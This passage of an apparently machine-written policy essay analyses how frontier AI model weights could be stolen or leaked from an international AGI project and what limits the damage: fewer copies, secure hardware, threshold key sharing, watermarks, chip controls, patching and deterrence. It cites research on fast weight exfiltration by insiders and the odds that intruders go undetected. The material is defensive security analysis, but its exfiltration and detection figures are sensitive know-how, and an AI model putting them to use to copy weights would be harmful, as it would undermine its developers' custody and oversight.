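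However, the project's leaders could cancel them. Forethought itself notes that a single project would share access because of a policy, whereas competing firms must share it to survive. If the leaders had already decided to keep all the power, a leak might be the only way to give others access, and an employee who feared a dictatorship might reasonably consider it. But the employee could be wrong about the leaders, and nobody could reverse the leak.

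The case for wide access to a leaked model depends mostly on whether defenders could cope with it. Wide access would help many people protect themselves if the model's dangerous abilities were mainly in hacking. But if it could help a small group start a pandemic, even a strong fear of dictatorship might not justify publishing it.

### How a theft could end an international project

States that join an international project give up developing frontier AI on their own. In return, they expect a share in the best model and some assurance that nobody else has one. A theft weakens both benefits. If an outside state has a copy, the members are obeying restrictions that don't apply to their strongest competitor.

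Member governments might also suspect each other, because their scientists and officials could have had access to the weights and investigators may be unable to prove who took them. Some governments would probably want to remove foreign staff from the most sensitive work. This might improve security, but it would also remove the people whose presence had assured other members that nobody was misusing the model.

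A state that no longer trusted the project could start a secret programme of its own as insurance. If other members discovered it, they would have the same reason to start theirs. Suppose ten countries belong to the project and each has a 99% chance of staying in any given year. For any one member, the chance that all nine others stay that year is about 91%. If a theft reduces each country's chance of staying to 95%, that figure falls to 63%. These figures assume that countries decide independently, but one important departure could persuade several others to leave.

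A member with few chips and no large AI laboratory would gain little from leaving and would lose access to the project's model. The United States and China have much better alternatives, and the departure of either would do the most harm because the project would then face the kind of competitor it was created to avoid. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which would make a new agreement harder to reach just as everyone was tightening security.

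A theft could instead bring members closer together if they agreed that an outsider was responsible and saw it as a common threat. They would be more likely to do so if the project could show convincingly how the thief got in.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests how spying can damage a partnership. Britain had contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with allies, partly because of revelations about a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. American and British officials were discussing closer cooperation again when Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy in the wartime British delegation, confessed in 1950. The talks collapsed, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958.

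## What could limit the damage before and after a theft?

Nobody can recall a stolen model, so most of the useful measures must be in place before a theft. These measures can lower the chance of a loss and narrow the capability gap. After a theft, the project and its allies can still limit how many holders can run the model and how much harm each one does.

### Fewer copies in fewer places

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the simplest way to lower the chance of a theft or leak. If each site holding a copy has an independent 3% chance per year of a theft or leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in a year is 22% with eight sites and 6% with two. Backups and researchers' test versions count as copies too.

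However, a project with only two sites is easier to shut down by accident or by force, and its member states may not trust the countries that host the sites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would spread its data centres among them, with half in the United States. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, in case the American government tried to take over the data centres.

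This would also give thieves more sites to choose from, so one compromise would be to run older models in all nine countries and keep the newest in one or two.

### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by running the model in an isolated part of the processor. The hardware encrypts the memory, restricts what goes in and out, and gives outsiders cryptographic proof of which code is running.

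*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 experts to rank what the field should work on, and places confidential computing fourth in importance. The large cloud providers already offer it, but even the most advanced versions depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them may be able to read the weights.

The experts ranked a more ambitious idea, the secure weight module, eighth. This sealed device would store the weights and do all the computing itself. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request, such as running the model on some text. If it detected someone trying to open it, it would erase its secrets. Even an administrator with full control of the surrounding computers couldn't request the weights, because the module would have no command for releasing them.

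No such module exists yet. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop casings that could resist a leading state, and think the complete device is probably several years from production. They want it to slow the model by less than 10%. A module that only runs finished models would also leave weights exposed during training, when researchers have to change them. A thief who couldn't steal the finished model might instead steal a version from the last weeks of training.

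A module doesn't prevent distillation either, because it still has to output the model's answers. The NSA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, which they could do without the weights.

### Keys that no member holds alone

In an international project, the most likely thief may be a member. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and distributing parts to the founding members, "if technically feasible", so that nobody can decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of those members agree.

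Dividing a key is easy. In a threshold scheme, as *CryptGPU* (2021) defines it, any group with at least a set number of shares can rebuild the secret. The usual method hides the secret in a curve. Suppose five states want any three of them to be able to unlock the weights, and the key is the number 7. A trusted machine picks a curve that starts at 7, such as

$$f(x) = 7 + 2x + x^2$$

and gives each state one point on it. The first state gets $f(1) = 10$, the second gets $f(2) = 15$, and the other three get 22, 31 and 42. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so any three states can work back to 7.

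Two states that collude learn nothing useful. The curve $3 + 8x - x^2$ also passes through 10 and 15, and it would make the key 3. There is a curve through those two points for every possible key. Real schemes use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes every key equally likely. But if three states are absent or refuse, the other two cannot recover the key, even if they have good reasons for wanting the model.

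The choice of threshold therefore trades theft against deadlock. If each state independently has a chance $p$ of losing its share, the chance that a thief gets at least $t$ of $n$ shares is

$$P = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The table assumes that each of five states has a 10% chance of losing its share over a year and a 10% chance of being absent or unwilling when the others want to unlock the weights.

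| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that the members are locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five shares looks like a good compromise, but the 0.9% figure is optimistic because states that protect their shares with the same equipment could lose them to the same flaw, and allies may collude.

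With nine founding members, Forethought's rule would require six shares to unlock the weights. Five colluding members couldn't unlock them, but if four members were absent, nobody could. Equal shares also wouldn't match the project's voting rules. Releasing the weights would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, would have a veto. But six of the other eight members could combine their shares and unlock the weights without it. The project could prevent this by always requiring the American share, but then the United States could lock everyone else out.

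A larger problem is that a divided key protects the weights only while they are locked. Once six members have unlocked the model to run it, whoever controls the data centre may be able to copy it. The scheme therefore suits a finished model in storage, perhaps during a pause, better than one in daily use.

Several research projects try to divide control of a model while it is running. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance and describes methods for computing on encrypted or divided data. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites used one of these methods to jointly fit a survival model for lymphoma patients, and decrypting each combined result required key shares from all three. The results matched those of an ordinary calculation to within about two parts in a trillion. But a frontier model may have a trillion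 parameters, compared with a survival model's handful of coefficients, and computing on encrypted data is far slower than normal computing.

*CryptGPU* gets more speed from graphics chips by dividing the data among three parties. It assumes that at most one party tries to learn the others' secrets and that this party otherwise follows the rules, an assumption that governments worried about collusion can't make.

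The most practical arrangement may be to combine both ideas, so that members send their shares of the key directly into a secure module and the unlocked weights never leave it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still called the secure-hardware approach hypothetical in 2024. The members would also have to trust the manufacturer, because in today's confidential computing the hardware vendor manages the keys by default. Nine governments that divided a key among themselves could therefore still depend on one American chip company.

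### What the NSA's warning changes

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA's December 2026 warning about encryption covered both quantum computing and discoveries by AI companies. Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack the mathematics behind two American standards for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist quantum attacks. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as used today, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

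Quantum computers would hardly weaken the encryption on the weights themselves. A project would probably encrypt such large files with a cipher like AES-256, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt them. AES-256 is still on the NSA's approved list, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. A quantum computer would reduce the work of guessing the key from about $2^{256}$ steps to $2^{128}$, which is still infeasible according to MTSI's *The Current State of Encryption Capabilities 2026* (2026). Dividing the key into shares is safer still, because if three shares are needed to rebuild it, no computer can work it out from two.

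Sending the shares to the members is riskier. Sending them over a network would normally rely on public-key encryption, the kind quantum computers threaten most. A spy agency could record the messages now and decrypt them years later, although it would need enough of the shares. Members could avoid this by having couriers deliver the shares by hand.

The warning matters most for custody hardware. A chip checks a digital signature before it accepts new firmware, its built-in software. Someone who could forge that signature might be able to install firmware that released the weights. The NSA says the algorithms behind these checks "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). A project that filled its data centres with modules with weak signatures might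 have to replace them all. Nobody has built the modules yet, so the designers can still choose better signatures.

Methods for computing on encrypted data are also worth re-examining. The one in the lymphoma study relies on lattice problems, the area of mathematics Anthropic's research concerned. Anthropic says its research poses no practical threat today, but a treaty meant to last for decades should allow members to change the encryption.

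### Narrowing the gap on purpose

A project can also make its weights less worth stealing by letting others have something nearly as good. Forethought's suggestions for spreading power would do this, especially its proposed rule on selling the weights of models trained with a tenth of the best model's effective computing power. Forethought also proposes cheap access to near-frontier models through the developer's servers.

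The tenfold rule would limit the gap to roughly a year of progress at the recent pace. Belfield thinks the largest training runs could use 10,000 times as much computing power in 2030 as GPT-4 did, growing nearly fourfold each year. Better methods have made training almost three times as efficient each year. Together, these trends increase effective computing power about tenfold a year.

On Epoch AI's index, a year of progress is about 14 points. Without the rule, a fast worldwide monopoly might be 50 points ahead after three years, so the rule would make a theft much less valuable. A project moving at a third of the pace would take about three years to gain a tenfold lead, and wouldn't have to sell anything until then.

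The drawback is that many more people would hold a weaker model. If thirty companies bought the weights and each had a 5% chance of losing them in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be 79%. The project should therefore sell only weights it would be willing to see on the public internet.

Sharing can lower the expected harm from a theft while raising the total harm from AI. The formula for expected harm from a theft can miss this increase because it counts only the extra harm a thief could do compared with the model the thief had before. If everyone already has a dangerous model, the formula gives a low figure for the harm from a theft.

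Sharing could also add critical attempts, because a company that starts one year behind the project is closer to the dangerous level and may be in more of a hurry. Someone who mainly fears loss of control would therefore want to share much less than someone who fears a dictatorship or a single well-armed thief.

Access through servers avoids part of this problem, though it still makes distillation possible. Early access for defenders, an even narrower measure, gives hospitals, software companies and power grids time to fix their weaknesses. This reduces the harm each thief can do but does not narrow the thief's own gap. Every additional organisation with access also has staff who can lose or sell a password.

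Sharing the project's benefits could also weaken the motive for theft. Under Forethought's 2026 proposal, countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to its models, a share of its equity and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. A government with this deal would gain less from stealing the weights, and might lose these benefits if caught. This would work best on countries with no hope of leading in AI. A great power that feared American domination might care more about having its own copy of the weights than about cheap access.

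### What still works after a theft

The table shows which measures help against a state that keeps its copy secret and which help mainly after a public leak.

| Measure | What it reduces | Against a secret state holder | After a public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Chance of a second theft, and harm if defenders get a warning | Everything else depends on it | Easy, because the leak is visible |
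| Marks in the weights | Chance of a second theft | Useful only if someone obtains the state's copy | Can identify the source |
| Chip and cloud limits | Number of able holders, and how many copies each runs | Weak if the state owns enough chips | Can stop large users but few small ones |
| Emergency patching | Harm per holder | Works, even if nobody knows who the thief is | Works, but attackers start immediately |
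| Agreements between states | Chance of theft, and harm afterwards | One of the few ways to influence the thief | Can speed up warnings and takedowns |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, find that a thief inside a developer's network might need far less time to steal model weights than defenders have assumed. They assume that defenders have a 0.1% chance of noticing an intruder each day, which would give the intruder a 69% chance of going unnoticed for a year. Raising the daily chance to 1% would lower this to about 3%, so even modest improvements in monitoring are valuable.

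Servers that only run a model should be easier to monitor than office computers, because they do one predictable job. But Brown and colleagues point out that demand on these servers varies widely, which can hide unusual activity.

Gekker and colleagues report that existing plans for responding to security incidents largely don't cover model theft. They recommend rehearsing such cases and deciding in advance who has the authority to take disruptive steps after a theft, such as cutting off access or freezing further training. Such steps protect the project's own systems and may prevent a second theft, but they don't affect the copy already stolen.

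### Marking each copy

A project can hide a different mark in each copy of its weights, so that investigators who find a stolen copy can tell where it came from. Brown and colleagues tested a mark that records the time and the data centre or server. The mark consists of tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer, and adding it took about a tenth of a second on a single AI chip.

Ordinary fine-tuning changed fewer than 3% of the mark's bits, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. However, the test used a small model and only about 1.2 million tokens of fine-tuning, and nobody tried to remove the mark on purpose, as a capable intelligence service certainly would. The paper's two other defences did worse. One raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10%, and the researchers found a way around much of the other.

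Marks are most useful after a public leak, when the project can download the files and check them. If a state keeps its copy secret, the project would first need a spy or defector to supply a copy. A distilled model probably wouldn't carry the mark, because it is trained on the original model's answers and the mark is in the weights.

In an international project, marking each site's copy of the weights differently could reduce suspicion among members after a leak. If the leaked files carried the Dutch site's mark, for example, members would know to investigate that site. They still wouldn't know who was responsible, because a member could avoid blame by stealing and leaking another member's copy.

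### Limiting chips and cloud services

Controls on chips can reduce the number of people holding stolen weights who are able to use them, but the controls have to be in place before a theft, since a government can't register millions of chips in the week after one. Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity, with random audits to check that owners still have their chips. Data centres would report how heavily customers used the chips, and American companies would have to tell the government about large foreign cloud jobs.

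Belfield designed these rules to catch secret training runs, which use huge numbers of chips for months. They are less suited to finding a stolen model. In one version, an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips, and a late reply suggests that the chip is busy with something its owner hasn't reported. The auditor doesn't learn what the chip is running, so they couldn't tell a stolen model from any other work.

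After a public leak, cloud companies could check customers' files for the leaked weights. Confidential computing, which protects the project's own model, would make this difficult because it prevents even the cloud company's administrators from seeing what a customer is running. Cloud companies could require customers to prove they are running approved software, but many honest customers would object to needing approval.

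None of this would do much against a state that ran the model in its own data centres. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would at least bar countries without a certified system of AI regulation from importing advanced chips. The threat of losing imports might deter a state that still needed them, but it would also encourage that state to make its own chips.

### Emergency patching

Fixing vulnerable systems reduces the harm that anyone with the model can do, even if the victims don't know who has it. Getting everyone to install the fixes takes the longest.

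Security upgrades can take years even when governments and the largest companies agree on them, as the response to the NSA's warning shows. According to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, the internet company Cloudflare moved its deadline for new encryption from 2029 to 2027 and hoped to upgrade most critical systems by the end of March. American and British authorities had aimed for the start of 2031. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives 2035 as the British deadline for large organisations to finish.

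Replacing encryption throughout a country is harder than fixing a single program, so these dates are a pessimistic guide to how long a fix would take. Still, a well-run technology company can apparently make such a change in months while much of the economy needs years, and a thief could use a stolen model within a week of taking it.

The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that can't be fixed in time, according to CBS News. For example, a water company could disconnect its pumps from the internet until it has replaced the old controls. Isolation is cruder than a patch and doesn't address biological weapons, but it also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

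### Notice and response between states

The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority of all. Deterrence depends on the thief's expected gain. If a copy is worth $V$ to a state, investigators have a chance $q$ of proving the theft, and the punishment would cost the state $L$, then stealing pays when

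$$V > qL$$

If a theft has a 10% chance of being proved, the punishment must be more than ten times the copy's value to the thief to deter it. Few governments could credibly threaten that without threatening war. Identifying marks and better detection raise the chance of proof, and offering the state legitimate access lowers the value of a stolen copy. If access reduced that value from 100 points to 40, the punishment would need to exceed 400 points instead of 1,000. Deterrence works on governments that have trade and alliances to lose, but hardly on criminals or on an employee acting out of conviction.

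Sharing information about incidents came second on the experts' list. Developers have reasons to keep quiet about a theft, including embarrassment, lawsuits and the wish to keep watching an intruder. Gekker and colleagues suggest legal protection for those who report in good faith, and tiers of access so that sensitive details reach only the people who need them. They also warn that the reporting system would itself be a valuable target, since a list of every developer's recent security failures would be useful to a thief.

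The encryption scare is an encouraging example. AI companies told the US government what they had found, and the NSA issued its advisory two days after Anthropic published its research. But that discovery reflected well on the companies, and they would find it much harder to admit that they had lost their best model.

States could agree in advance how quickly a project must tell other governments about a theft, who investigates and which systems everyone patches first. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already have arrangements for sharing secrets, which is one reason Forethought chose them as founding members. An agreement among only these five would help after a public leak or a criminal theft, but if China had taken the weights, the agreement would not cover the government whose behaviour mattered most.

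If the project discovered a dangerous flaw in the stolen model, it could warn the thief's government and offer the tests that reveal the flaw. This could be worthwhile even though it would be galling and might seem to reward the theft. That government would also suffer if its copy got out of control, and it would have little chance of learning about the flaw from anyone else.
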